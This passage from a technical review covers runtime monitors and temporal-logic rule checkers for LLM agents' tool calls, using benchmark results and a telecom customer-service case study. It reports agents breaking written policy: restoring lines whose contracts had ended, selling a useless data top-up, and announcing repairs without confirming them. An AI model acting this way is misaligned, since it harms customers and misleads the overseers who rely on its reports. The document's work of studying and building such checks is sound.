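Before(check, delete) is not equivalent to the backup rule, although it looks similar. It is true of E2, where the agent checked B before its first deletion but then broke the rule by deleting C unchecked. It is false of E3, where the agent kept the rule because it deleted nothing.

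The temporal operators don't help if one combines them with the built-in predicates, because these describe the trace as a whole and are true at every position or at none. On E1, for example, G(Called(delete) → F Called(check)) is true, although the agent never checks anything after its deletion. To express the order of particular steps, one needs user-defined predicates that look at the current position. If delete(x) and check(x) are predicates of that kind, the backup rule becomes

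∀x ∈ Deleted: ¬delete(x) W check(x).

For every folder that the agent deleted, no deletion of the folder occurs until the agent has checked it. "Deleted" is a *domain extractor*, a function that collects values from the trace, here from the arguments of the deletion calls. The checker then replaces the quantifier with one copy of the formula per value. On E2 the extractor returns B and C:

| x | Formula | Value on E2 |
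|---|---|---|
| B | ¬delete(B) W check(B) | true |
| C | ¬delete(C) W check(C) | false |

The rule requires both copies to be true, so E2 violates it. On E3 the extractor returns nothing, so the universal statement is vacuously true, while a "there is" statement would be false.

The extractor needs as much care as the formula. If it collected the folders that the agent had *checked*, it would return only B on E2, and the rule would pass despite the unchecked deletion of C. Nested quantifiers also multiply the work, since two quantifiers that each range over 50 values produce 2,500 copies.

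### The compliance score

A procedure in AgentLTL is a set of rules κᵢ with positive weights wᵢ. The compliance score of a trace is

C = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If every rule counts equally, one arithmetic error can make the score drop sharply, because every later call that depends on the wrong number is also wrong. Elkoussy and Perez therefore sort the rules into six layers and give the smallest weight to those that check exact arguments.

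| Layer | What it requires | Weight per rule |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | the right branch, and not the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| L2 | arguments that follow directly from the prompt | 1.5 |
| L3 | the overall order of calls | 4.0 |
| L4 | the order within pairs of calls | 3.0 |
| L5 | the right number of calls | 3.0 |
| L6 | exact arguments, including computed ones | 1.0 |

The sample output comes from a task where tool_a returns 8, 2 and 46. The agent has to call tool_b for each number and then pass the three results to tool_d, which adds them up. Six rules with a total weight of 17 apply. The recorded run (a, b, b, b, d) satisfies all six. The other two runs in the table are invented. In one, the agent skips a number, and in the other, it calls tool_d before it has any results to add.

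| Rule | Weight | a, b, b, b, d | a, b, b, d | a, d, b, b, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tool_a is called (L1) | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| tool_a comes before tool_d (L4) | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| at least three branch calls (L5) | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| tool_b is called at least three times (L5) | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| tool_b comes before tool_d (L3) | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| tool_d is called (L1) | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
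| Score | 17 | 17/17 = 1.00 | 11/17 = 0.65 | 13/17 = 0.76 |

Skipping a number lowers the score by 6 points because the omission violates two overlapping rules. Skipping two numbers lowers it by the same amount. The run that calls tool_d too early gets a better score, although tool_d then has no real results to add. An agent that called tool_b three times on the number 8 would score 1.00 because this list contains no rules about arguments.

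The score is the weighted share of rules that one trace satisfies, not how often an agent follows a given rule. Suppose a procedure has ten rules of equal weight, one of which is the backup rule. One agent breaks the backup rule in every run but follows the other nine, so it always scores 0.9. Another agent follows all ten rules in nine runs out of ten and breaks all ten in the remaining run, so it also averages 0.9, even though it usually checks before deleting and the first agent never does. Telling them apart requires the results for each rule, which the software also reports.

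The number of violations within a run is also lost. If the agent had skipped one of the six checks in E5, it would have violated the backup rule and lost the rule's whole weight, just as if it had skipped all six.

### Seven models under three settings

Elkoussy and Perez built a benchmark from 12 templates, such as a loop, a branch or a list to process item by item. Each template has five difficulty levels, and the tasks need 2 to 50 tool calls. A program generates each task together with a reference trace and derives the rules from that trace. The tools do integer arithmetic and most have names like tool_a, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names.

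The experiments ran seven language models 360 times in each of three settings. In the baseline setting, the model works undisturbed and the software scores the finished trace. Under *block-and-warn*, the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. *Soft-block* ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

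| Model | Compliance: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
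| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average, but only because two models improved a great deal. The other five got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became more compliant while its correct answers fell from 94% to 71%. Soft-block reduced correct answers for every model, presumably because a run that ends early often has no answer.

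Without enforcement, the models mostly chose the right tools and arguments but failed on order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied only 15% of the rules on overall order, yet nearly always found the right answer. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts, such as issuing calls in parallel that should be sequential. Some of these failures may be harmless. For example, if the list were 8, 3 and 46, with tool_b for even numbers and tool_c for odd ones, the reference order would be b, c, b. An agent that handled both even numbers first would get the same total but fail the order rule.

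How much such failures affect the compliance score depends on the chosen weights. The order and count layers (L3 to L5) carry about 73% of the total weight. Qwen3-Next-80B has the second-highest baseline compliance largely because it is relatively good at order. It drops to fifth place if we average only the pass rates for branches, arguments and counts. Order deserves a high weight for a bank that must verify a customer before every payment, but it may not matter to someone who only wants the sum of a list.

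The synthetic tasks have a similar limitation. Each rule comes from a correct reference trace, so it is correct for at least one way of doing the task. In a real deployment, experts would have to write the rules, and an agent could follow a bad rule perfectly. The arithmetic tools also never time out or return ambiguous results. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge both points and say they don't know whether the figures would hold in messier environments.

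### Training on the score

A graded score can serve as a training signal because a run that gets most of the procedure right scores higher than one that gets it all wrong. Elkoussy and Perez used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward depended on the compliance score, a quarter on the answer, and a quarter on how closely the calls matched the reference trace.

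The model was tested on 39 tasks built from two patterns kept out of its training. Correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% (from 3 tasks to 18), and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. The paper's abstract reports these gains as 38 and 17.5 percentage points. On another 39 tasks, with familiar patterns but unfamiliar tool names, correct answers rose by the same 38 points and compliance by 12.5. On the full benchmark, the trained model needed about 9 calls per run instead of 50, and its correct answers rose from 13% to 57%.

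The model therefore seems to have learned something about following procedures, not just particular names. But the reward also depended on correct answers and on matching the reference, so the gains can't be credited to the compliance score alone. After training, the model also did worse on a small nested-loop pattern, dropping from six correct answers out of seven to one.

### Checking answers against what the agent read

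One of the rules concerns whether an answer rests on evidence. It uses a quantifier over the agent's final answer a:

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ).

Here ent(a) contains the file paths, function names and other identifiers in the answer, and out(τ) contains the identifiers in the files that the agent read during the trace τ. In one run, the agent had to find a function in the plotting library matplotlib. It listed three directories, opened no files and named a plausible but wrong location. The rule flagged the answer as ungrounded.

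Elkoussy and Perez applied the rule to 1,917 runs in which three models answered questions about 16 software repositories. At most about 4% of any model's answers were both correct and grounded. The rule is strict. A path that the agent saw only in a directory listing doesn't count as evidence, and a single unsupported name makes the whole answer ungrounded. One long answer failed even though 53 of its 76 names were supported. So a correct but "ungrounded" answer didn't necessarily come from the model's memory.

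Refusals also satisfy the rule vacuously, because they contain no names to check. When a stricter prompt told the models to answer only from files they had read, the share of grounded answers rose, but 92% of those from Qwen3.5-397B and 71% of those from Gemma-4-31B were refusals.

Elkoussy and Perez also used another language model to judge whether each answer was supported by the trace. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of runs, hardly better than chance. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would agree on about 75% even if their verdicts were unrelated. These figures imply that the rule and the judge both accepted only about 2.5% of answers, so the rule rejected more than half of the answers the judge accepted. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the judge treats the rule as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

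### "Authenticate before accessing data" in two other languages

A shop's agent should confirm who a customer is before it looks up an order. This rule has the same form as the backup rule, but it also requires that the customer identified in the first call own the order looked up in the second. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write it as a *before* statement in their language, Agent-C. The statement includes the call to get_order_details, the earlier call to find_user_id_by_email and three conditions: the search found a user, that user owns the order, and the order exists.

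Agent-C translates the statement into a first-order logic formula. It requires that, for every call at position i that requests order o, a successful search at some position j < i returned the owner of o. An SMT solver, which determines whether a formula can be made true, then tests the trace with the proposed call added. Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's database, since the earlier tool calls may not contain that information.

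Agent-C checks each call while the model is still writing it and, if the call would break the rule, makes the model generate another one. On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models also completed slightly more tasks. The 100% measures compliance with the rules as written. The shop's policy accepts identification by email or by name and postcode, but the statement above covers only email, so on its own it would block a customer who had identified herself the other way.

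Sheffler (2025), in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, adapts a style of rule from the testing of computer chips. In his language, *a + b* means that a holds now and b at the next event, and *a >> b* means that if a holds now, b must hold at the next event. One of his rules for a group of three agents is

xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather.

After control passes to the greeting agent, the next call must be the greeting, and the call after that must return control to the weather agent. In ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no rule failed. When a much smaller model ran the greeting and farewell agents, the rules flagged three runs out of ten. In the example Sheffler describes, the small model greeted the user and then transferred control to the greeting agent again.

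These operators suit rules about the next few events, but authentication may have happened long ago. Sheffler gives no authentication example, but his predicates can run any Python function, so a developer could store a variable that becomes true after a successful login. The rule tested at every call would then be *noAccess | loggedIn*, where the bar means "or". The variable serves the same purpose as the bit in Havelund and Roşu's monitors, but the developer must maintain it by hand. If orders have different owners, the developer would also have to store the user's identity.

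### What a checker can decide before a call

Agent-C, Sheffler's monitor and AgentLTL's blocking settings all check a call before it executes, so they have the tool and its arguments but not the result. Only some violations are certain at that point.

| Rule | When a violation is certain |
|---|---|
| check a folder before deleting it | before the deletion executes |
| call a tool at most n times | before call n + 1 executes |
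| no tool result may contain a card number | after the call, when the result arrives |
| call a tool exactly n times | before call n + 1 if there are too many, at the end if there are too few |
| check a folder at some point after deleting it | at the end of the run |

In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) record calls and results as separate events. This makes the third kind of rule easy to state, but they check it only after the run.

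Elkoussy and Perez call a rule *enforceable* if it has a bad prefix, and check all other rules only at the end of the run. InOrder is not enforceable under this definition, because the agent could still carry out the whole sequence from the beginning, whatever calls it has already made. CalledWith isn't enforceable either, because the agent can always make the required call later. Yet 92% of the roughly 135,000 interventions under block-and-warn concerned L2 and L3, the two layers built on these predicates. The software must have used stricter tests there, perhaps like the pairwise order rule that the sample output lists under L3. If it blocked calls after which the agent could still have satisfied the rule, that might help explain why five models gave fewer correct answers.

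Blocking a tool call can do damage even when the block is justified. If an agent has already taken money from one account and the checker stops the payment into the other, the books no longer balance. Elkoussy and Perez tested only tools without such side effects, and they leave open when a checker should block, undo earlier steps or call a person.

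## Twenty rules checked on 456 customer-service runs

The rules in AgentLTL's benchmark came from a correct run of each task, but a company would normally start from a written policy. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, turned the policy of a fictional telephone company into twenty temporal rules and checked them on 456 stored runs.

The runs come from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *τ²-Bench*). In its telecom part, an agent helps a customer whose phone has lost service, mobile data or picture messaging. The agent can look up accounts, restore suspended lines and sell extra data. A second language model plays the customer and operates the phone. The agent attempted each of the 114 tasks four times.

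The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and the benchmark scored 225 of its 456 runs (49%) as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports 3,608 successes in 4,050 telecom runs (89%) for eight newer model families. The figures below therefore illustrate a method but don't show how current agents behave.

### From a policy sentence to a rule

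Huang's rules have the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do that". *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) uses the same form for instruction documents that agents consult. One of its rules is that when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use Excel formulas. If the agent never adds a calculated value, the run does not *cover* the rule. Otherwise, the run passes or fails. These three outcomes correspond to the earlier labels "does not apply", "holds" and "fails".

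In their procedure, a language model proposes candidate rules and people audit them. The auditors check that each candidate comes from the text, imposes a duty and concerns something observable. They also merge duplicates, repair conditions and split sentences that contain two duties.

One sentence in the telecom policy requires the agent to make only one tool call at a time and not to write to the customer in the same message as a call. Huang's list splits this sentence into two rules. The agent followed the first (rule 10) in all 456 runs and broke the second (rule 11) in 452. It would have broken a single combined rule in the same 452 runs, and that result would not have shown that it always followed the first half.

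Rule 7 comes from a sentence about suspended lines. The agent may not lift a suspension if the line's contract end date is in the past, even if the customer has paid every overdue bill. The rule has two parts:

- Applicability condition: a tool result has shown the agent that the contract for line ℓ has ended.
- Obligation: from then on, the agent does not restore line ℓ.

The policy sentence is about the contract itself, but the labelling function evaluates the condition from a record of the contract. It has to find the end date in a tool result and compare that date with the simulation's date, 25 February 2025.

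Every rule in the study has the form

G ∀x (ρ(x) → χ(x)),

where ρ is the applicability condition and χ the obligation. They correspond to the activator and target that process miners use with Declare. A run is *applicable* if F ∃x ρ(x) is true of it, and *violating* if the rule itself is false of it. Each rule therefore gets two counts, which reveal whether a clean record is vacuous. On a benchmark called SkillsBench, Tan and colleagues found that runs covered only 39% to 46% of the rules on average. In the telecom runs, each of the twenty rules applied at least 32 times.

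### Rule 7 in its future and past forms

Let ended(ℓ) be true at a step where a tool result shows that the contract for line ℓ has ended, and restore(ℓ) at a step where the agent restores the line. In its future form, rule 7 is

G ∀ℓ (ended(ℓ) → G ¬restore(ℓ)).

In its past form, it is

G ∀ℓ (restore(ℓ) → ¬O ended(ℓ)).

Both formulas exclude only runs in which ended(ℓ) is true at some step i and the same line is restored at a step j ≥ i, so they are true of the same finished runs. The future form restricts the steps from i onward, and the past form restricts the steps up to j.

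Only the past form can be tested before a call. When the record arrives, G ¬restore(ℓ) depends on calls the agent has not made yet, so its truth cannot be determined at that step. When the agent proposes a restoration, the past form depends only on that call and earlier results. The guard for the backup rule therefore works here too. It keeps one bit per line, sets it to 1 when a record shows an ended contract, and then blocks restorations of that line. A monitor built from the future form would need the same bit to track which lines had triggered the rule.

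In the guard's version of the formula, restore(ℓ) must mean "the agent *proposes* to restore ℓ", because a check made after the restoration is too late to prevent it. O includes the present step, so ended(ℓ) must also ignore anything the restoration itself returns.

The table follows one of the violating runs.

| Steps | What happens | Bit for line L1002 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | The agent looks up the line. It is suspended, and its contract ended on 31 January 2025. | 1 |
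| 14–27 | The customer pays an overdue bill. | 1 |
| 28 | The agent restores the line. | 1, so this call breaks rule 7 |
| 37 | The agent transfers the customer to a human colleague. | 1 |

Huang replayed the recorded restorations through such a guard, which rejected the offending call in all 30 violating runs. If every restoration has to pass through the guard and the guard keeps the full history, the prohibition holds on every run of the guarded agent. The replay doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have explained the situation to the customer or tried something worse.

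Not every rule has a past form that a guard can enforce. Rule 15 requires a diagnostic test after each change to the phone, and a guard cannot make an agent run a test by refusing calls.

### Which adverb each rule earns

The table gives the counts for seven of the twenty rules. "Usually" means that the agent complied in more than half of the applicable runs, and "usually not" means that it complied in fewer than half.

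| Rule | Applicable runs | Violating runs | Complied | Claim about these runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16. Check data usage before selling extra data | 181 | 0 | 100% | The agent always did this. |
| 6. Read the line's record before restoring it | 83 | 0 | 100% | The agent always did this. |
| 3. Check the bill again after a payment | 83 | 2 | 98% | The agent usually did this. |
| 19. Enable roaming when required | 93 | 36 | 61% | The agent usually did this. |
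| 14. Confirm that the SIM card works after reseating it | 218 | 118 | 46% | The agent usually did not do this. |
| 12. Check the status bar before changing phone settings (no-service faults) | 113 | 92 | 19% | The agent usually did not do this. |
| 7. Do not restore a line after a record shows an ended contract | 32 | 30 | 6% | The agent usually did not comply. |

Each percentage is based on the runs in which the rule applied, like "episodes with a deletion" in the backup log. A run with three payments and one missing check counts as one violation, so the 98% for rule 3 is the share of runs in which the agent followed up every payment. If the threshold for "usually" were 90%, rule 19 would no longer be labeled "usually".

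Rule 7 depends on its restrictor in a way that is easy to overlook, because its two forms are equivalent. The future form has the ended contract in its if-clause, and 32 runs contain one. The past form has the restoration there. Rule 6 applies when the agent restores a line, so presumably 83 runs contain a restoration. The agent broke rule 7 in 30 of these 83 and kept it in the other 53, which is 64%. Both of the following claims are then true:

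- When a record showed an ended contract, the agent usually restored the line anyway.
- When the agent restored a line, it usually had no record of an ended contract.

The two forms are equivalent for an "always" claim, but for a "usually" claim they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the agent follows the rule. The first claim answers the question most people would ask about a prohibition. In the second count's 53 additional successes, no record showed an ended contract, so the agent had nothing to disregard.

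The figure for rule 12 looks nearly as bad as the one for rule 7, but it is weaker evidence against the agent because Huang's checker decided whether rules 12, 17, 18 and 20 applied by using the benchmark's own list of what was wrong with each phone, which the agent never saw. The wording of rule 12 may also be too strict. In the policy that Barres and colleagues print, the status-bar check "can be used" to find out whether a customer has a service problem, and a network check is accepted instead for airplane mode. In one of their sample conversations, the customer runs the network check, finds airplane mode on, and switches it off at the agent's request. If rule 12 requires the status-bar check, as its short wording suggests, it would count this sensible diagnosis as a violation. However, Huang also took rules from a troubleshooting workflow, which may prescribe the order more strictly.

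### Violations that the benchmark scored as successes

The benchmark scored 22 of the 30 runs that violate rule 7 as successes, including the one in the table above. That task's score required only that the agent transfer the customer to a person, which it did. Huang points out that the score can require actions but can't forbid them.

Huang then added further methods one at a time and counted how many runs at least one of them flagged.

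| Method added | Runs it flags | Flagged by any method so far | Runs that no other method flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Early-warning monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The support check, explained in the next two parts of this section, tests whether the agent had a recorded reason for its actions. The guard adds no runs to the total because the rule checker had already flagged all 30 violations.

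The rule checker contributes by far the most. It flags 160 of the 225 runs that the benchmark scored as successes, or 71%. Newer models in other domains show a similar gap. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from the benchmark's predecessor, and found that between 27% and 78% of the successes violated procedure. The percentages are not directly comparable, because that study used GPT-5 to judge the runs and included communication faults, such as telling a customer about a policy that does not exist.

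The total of 407 flagged runs depends on a judgment about which rules matter. It excludes rule 11, which bans writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, because Huang treated it as a formatting rule. With rule 11 included, the rule checker alone would flag at least 452 of the 456 runs. Leaving it out seems reasonable, since a few words of explanation next to a call harm nobody.

The early-warning monitor is a statistical classifier that reads the beginning of a run and raises an alarm if the run resembles those that later failed. It was first trained on the benchmark's scores. That version raised an alarm in 161 of the 231 runs scored as failures, where 93 would be expected by chance, but in none of the 30 runs that violate rule 7. Its agreement with the score does not make the score more credible, because the monitor was trained to reproduce it. After Huang trained the monitor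 on rule 7 violations instead, it caught 22 of the 30, though 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

### A check performed and ignored

In all 181 runs in which the agent sold extra data, it first checked how much the customer had used, as rule 16 requires. In one of these runs, the customer's mobile data was not working. The agent looked up the line and told the customer that they had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes. Troubleshooting the network mode, VPN and roaming and restarting the phone did not restore the connection. The agent checked the usage again, found it unchanged, and told the customer that there was plenty left. In the next step, it sold the customer another gigabyte for two dollars, which satisfied the rule because it had checked the usage first.

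Under the policy, a customer who exceeds the plan's limit loses the data connection, and a top-up is one of two remedies. This customer was well below the limit, so the top-up could not have helped. The agent still broke none of the audited rules, because it had checked the usage, obtained the price and kept the top-up under the two-gigabyte maximum. The benchmark scored the run as a failure, presumably because the connection still did not work.

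The formula O check(ℓ) is true once a check has occurred, whatever it found. The backup rule avoids this weakness because its check(x) counts only successful checks, and a rule about data sales needs a similar predicate. Let exhausted(ℓ) be true at a step where a reading shows that line ℓ has no data left. Then

G ∀ℓ (refuel(ℓ) → O exhausted(ℓ))

requires a reading that justifies the sale. Huang's support check includes this test, and five runs fail it. Since rule 16 holds in all 181 runs, the agent must have checked the usage in those five as well, without ever finding the allowance exhausted. So the agent always checked before selling data, but the check supported the sale in only 176 of 181 runs.

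Restorations follow the same pattern on a larger scale. The agent read the line's record before every restoration, as rule 6 requires, so an audit using only that rule would have found no violations. But in 30 of the 83 runs with restorations, the agent restored the line after reading that the contract had ended.

The improved formula can still fail. Suppose the agent finds the allowance exhausted, sells a gigabyte and immediately sells another. O exhausted(ℓ) is true for the second sale too, although the first may have solved the problem. With left(ℓ) for a reading that shows data remaining, a stricter version is

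G ∀ℓ (refuel(ℓ) → Y((¬refuel(ℓ) ∧ ¬left(ℓ)) S exhausted(ℓ))).

The formula requires an earlier reading that showed the allowance was exhausted, with no sale or contrary reading since. To write each of these formulas, the author must work out what justifies the action and what would remove that justification.

### Asking whether the reasons still stand

Huang's logic has two tiers. The outer tier is the temporal logic used so far. The inner tier describes which claims support an action at the moment the agent takes it, and is meant to handle reasons in general so that nobody has to write a new formula for each action.

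It builds on a system for long conversations from *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A language model, the *interpreter*, reads each new message or tool result and updates a map of claims. The map records which claims contradict each other and which depend on others. Each claim is labeled active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Only active and resolved claims *stand*. When new information undermines a claim, the claim stays in the map and only its label changes.

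An action a is *grounded* if the map contains an argument for taking it, and that argument and everything it rests on, directly or indirectly, still stand. To test this, a program starts at the argument for a and follows the links to the claims beneath it. The action is not grounded if there is no argument for it, or if the argument or any of those claims does not stand. The links never form a loop, so the search ends, and it takes time proportional to the size of the map.

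For the sale of the extra gigabyte at step 48, the map would look like this:

| Claim | Where it comes from | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The customer has used 8.7 of 15 GB. | reading at step 20 | yes |
| B. The customer has used 8.7 of 15 GB. | reading at step 46 | yes |
| C. The data allowance is exhausted. | the premise that a top-up needs | no, A and B contradict it |
| D. The agent should sell a top-up. | rests on C | not grounded, because C does not stand |

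Groundedness can then serve as a predicate in a temporal formula. The formula

F ∃a (execute(a) ∧ ¬grounded(a))

is true of a run in which the agent at some step carried out an action without standing support.

Huang states that the inner tier covers only what the recorded context represents as standing, not the model's internal beliefs. Whether the agent sold the gigabyte as a last resort or for no reason anyone could state, the recorded facts contradict the premise that a top-up needs. The interpreter also has to supply the link between D and C, and a different interpreter might draw it differently.

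An action can break a rule even when it is grounded, and it can turn out well without being grounded. In one run, the agent restored a line whose contract had expired after making every relevant check, so the support check did not flag the action. Huang proposes entering each rule into the map as a claim that contradicts any action the rule forbids, and giving these claims priority. With this change, all 30 forbidden restorations become ungrounded.

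In the experiment, Huang used two fixed tests instead of an interpreter and argument maps. The first is the test for exhausted data. The second requires a healthy diagnostic result after the agent's last change and before the agent tells the customer the fault is fixed. Both tests depend only on earlier events, so the outer tier can express them. The 117 flagged runs show that asking about reasons finds problems the audited rules miss, but not that the argument maps would work on these logs.

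Of the 117 runs, 112 failed the test about fixed faults, and 71 of the 117 counted as successes. The agent had often announced a repair without confirming it, and the repair had often worked. Announcing a repair that did not happen is a different error, which Advani studied in newer models and found in only 3% of failed telecom runs.

He and colleagues proved that if a premise is withdrawn, the system identifies exactly the claims recorded in its maps as depending on that premise. They tested the system by asking models questions about facts that had changed in the course of a text. On the simpler questions in one benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.46–0.95, depending on the model, to 0.94–0.98. But the benchmark supplied the updates in a structured form, so the interpreter could not misread them.

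### Two runs with the same log

Suppose two runs produce identical logs, but a property P is true of one and false of the other. Huang proves that no checker can then judge both correctly from the log alone. The argument takes four steps:

1. The checker receives only the log, so it receives the same input for both runs.
2. From the same input, it produces the same verdict.
3. The correct verdicts differ, because P is true of one run and false of the other.
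4. The checker's verdict is therefore wrong for at least one of them.

This holds for any checker, whether it is a temporal formula, a language model or a committee of experts. Randomizing its reports does not help either. If a checker reports a violation with probability p on one of these logs, it does so with probability p on the other. Its probability of error is then 1 − p on the run that violates the property and p on the run that doesn't, and these always add up to one.

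The converse is also true. If runs with the same log always agree on P, then assigning each possible log the answer its runs share gives a correct checker. The proof shows only that such a checker exists, not how to find one or run it in a reasonable time.

One example is the rule that the agent never restores a line whose contract has *actually* ended. Suppose one customer renewed last week but the company has not updated its database, while a second customer's contract really has ended. The agent sees the same record in both cases and restores both lines. The logs are identical, but only the second restoration breaks the rule. Rule 7 avoids this problem because it refers to the record, whose contents appear in the log. However, it also counts the first restoration as a violation, although that customer's contract had not ended. The two rules agree only if the company's records are complete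 and up to date.

The same proof applies to the guard if "everything up to the proposed call" replaces "the log". Two runs that agree up to that point can differ afterwards, so no guard can decide a property that depends on later steps. Rule 7 therefore had to be put into its past form. An assessor with extra information can decide more than the agent could, as with the four rules that use the benchmark's list of faults.

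A similar limit applies to how agents behave. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations may match. They prove that if everything the agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, the agent is equally likely to act without first asking the user either way. Their experiments with 36 older agents came close to this. When the search returned only the first match, the agents acted in 80% of runs with one matching record and 79% of runs with two. When the search listed both records, they acted in 20% of runs with two.

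Three of the newest Claude and GPT models never acted when the search listed or counted a second record, but they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when it returned only the first match, with no sign of another. Better models used the warning when they had it, so the remedy was a more informative search. An auditor likewise needs a more informative log.

### How far the results can be trusted

The counts are probably accurate, because a second, separately written program agreed with the first on all 9,120 combinations of rule and run. But both programs used the same rule texts, so their agreement does not show that the rules capture what the policy means. People audited the twenty rules and repaired two, but only a language model audited the support tests.

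The list of rules is also incomplete. For example, the policy allows the agent to lift a suspension after the customer has paid all overdue bills, but none of the twenty rules, at least as worded in Huang's table, forbids lifting it earlier. Huang does not treat the 49 unflagged runs as compliant, because the agent may have broken parts of the policy that the twenty rules don't cover.

The simulated customer may have caused some violations. Barres and colleagues had people review 50 telecom conversations in which GPT-4.1 was the agent, and in eight of them the customer ended the conversation too early. If a customer leaves right after changing a setting, the agent has no chance to request the diagnostic that rule 15 requires, but the finished log still violates the rule. This could account for some of the 23 violations of rule 15. It can't explain the violations of rule 7, which are actions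 the agent took.

All the main results come from one domain, telecom, and one configuration of model, prompt and tools. Telecom suits this method well because end dates and gigabytes appear as plain values in tool results. Other domains may need predicates that their logs don't record. Huang also ran the early-warning monitors on a second set of telecom runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a different version of the policy. That set contained 22 violations of rule 7, and the monitor trained on scores again detected none of them.

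Seven of the twenty rules had no violations, and Huang treats them as established only for these 456 runs. Even for rule 10, which the agent followed every time, Huang calculates that the true violation rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

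## Missing records and predicates read from text

Unlike Huang's rule about ended contracts, many rules depend on things that no tool result contains, such as whether a message includes a patient's full medical record or whether an agent greeted a customer warmly. The log may also be missing entries at the time of the audit. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) handles both problems for the US privacy rule on health information, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its method relies on people to judge the difficult predicates. A more recent method uses a language model instead, which can read far more text than an auditor but makes mistakes.

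### Policies over incomplete logs

HIPAA limits when hospitals and doctors may pass on a patient's information. Garg and colleagues write its clauses in first-order temporal logic, with quantifiers over people, messages and moments in time. A program can decide the *objective* predicates from the log, such as send(q, p, m), meaning that q sent message m to p, but the *subjective* predicates need human judgement. For example, a hospital may give the police information about a dead patient if it believes the death was suspicious, and a program can't check from the log whether the hospital believed this.

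On a given log, each atomic statement (a predicate with its arguments filled in) is true, false or unknown. It can be unknown for four reasons:

- It is subjective, and nobody has judged it yet.
- It concerns the future.
- The information is on another system. A hospital might keep messages in one database and staff roles in another.
- The log has gaps in the past, so even the list of relevant moments may be incomplete.

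As the log grows, unknown statements become true or false. The theory assumes that they never change again after that.

Quantifiers cause a further difficulty because a program can't check infinitely many possible messages. But a rule about sending concerns only messages that somebody sent. Garg and colleagues therefore give every quantifier a restrictor, a condition whose satisfying cases a program must be able to list. A quick test of the formula, called a mode check, verifies this in advance. The restrictor "somebody sent message m, and m has a tag for patient q" passes because the program can find the messages in the log and then read each message's tags. It fails with the two halves swapped because the program would have to read a message's tags before finding the message.

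Subjective predicates are not allowed in a restrictor, because an auditor would then have to make all the judgements just to find out which cases the rule covers.

The algorithm, called *reduce*, takes a policy and the current log and returns a *residual policy*, which contains the parts of the policy that the log does not determine. It replaces each true or false statement with its value and keeps the unknown ones. For a universal quantifier, it lists the cases that satisfy the restrictor, writes out one copy of the rule for each, and adds a copy of the original rule for any cases that appear later. Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates, that the residual policy agrees with the original on every extension of the log, and that any atomic statement left for the current cases still has an unknown value.

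### Alice's request in two rounds

One of their examples concerns people who ask for their own information. Somebody in the records department must respond at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. Slightly simplified, the clause is

∀t ∀p ∀a (req(p, a, t) → ∃t′ ∃q ∃m (t ≤ t′ ≤ t + 30 ∧ records(q, t′) ∧ send(q, p, m, t′) ∧ contains(m, p, a) ∧ ∀t″ (t ≤ t″ < t′ → ¬feasible(p, a, t″)))).

If person p requests item a on day t, then on some day t′ within the limit, a member q of the records department sends p a message m that contains a, and it was not feasible to respond on any earlier day t″. The subjective predicates are "feasible" and "contains", the latter because messages are free text.

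In the first round, the log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7. The only request is Alice's, who asked for her medical record on day 3, and nobody has replied. The residual policy has two parts:

- Somebody in the records department must respond to Alice, as the clause requires, by day 33.
- The original clause applies to every other request.

By the second round, the log has an entry for day 11, when Bob sent Alice a message M.

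| Statement | Value |
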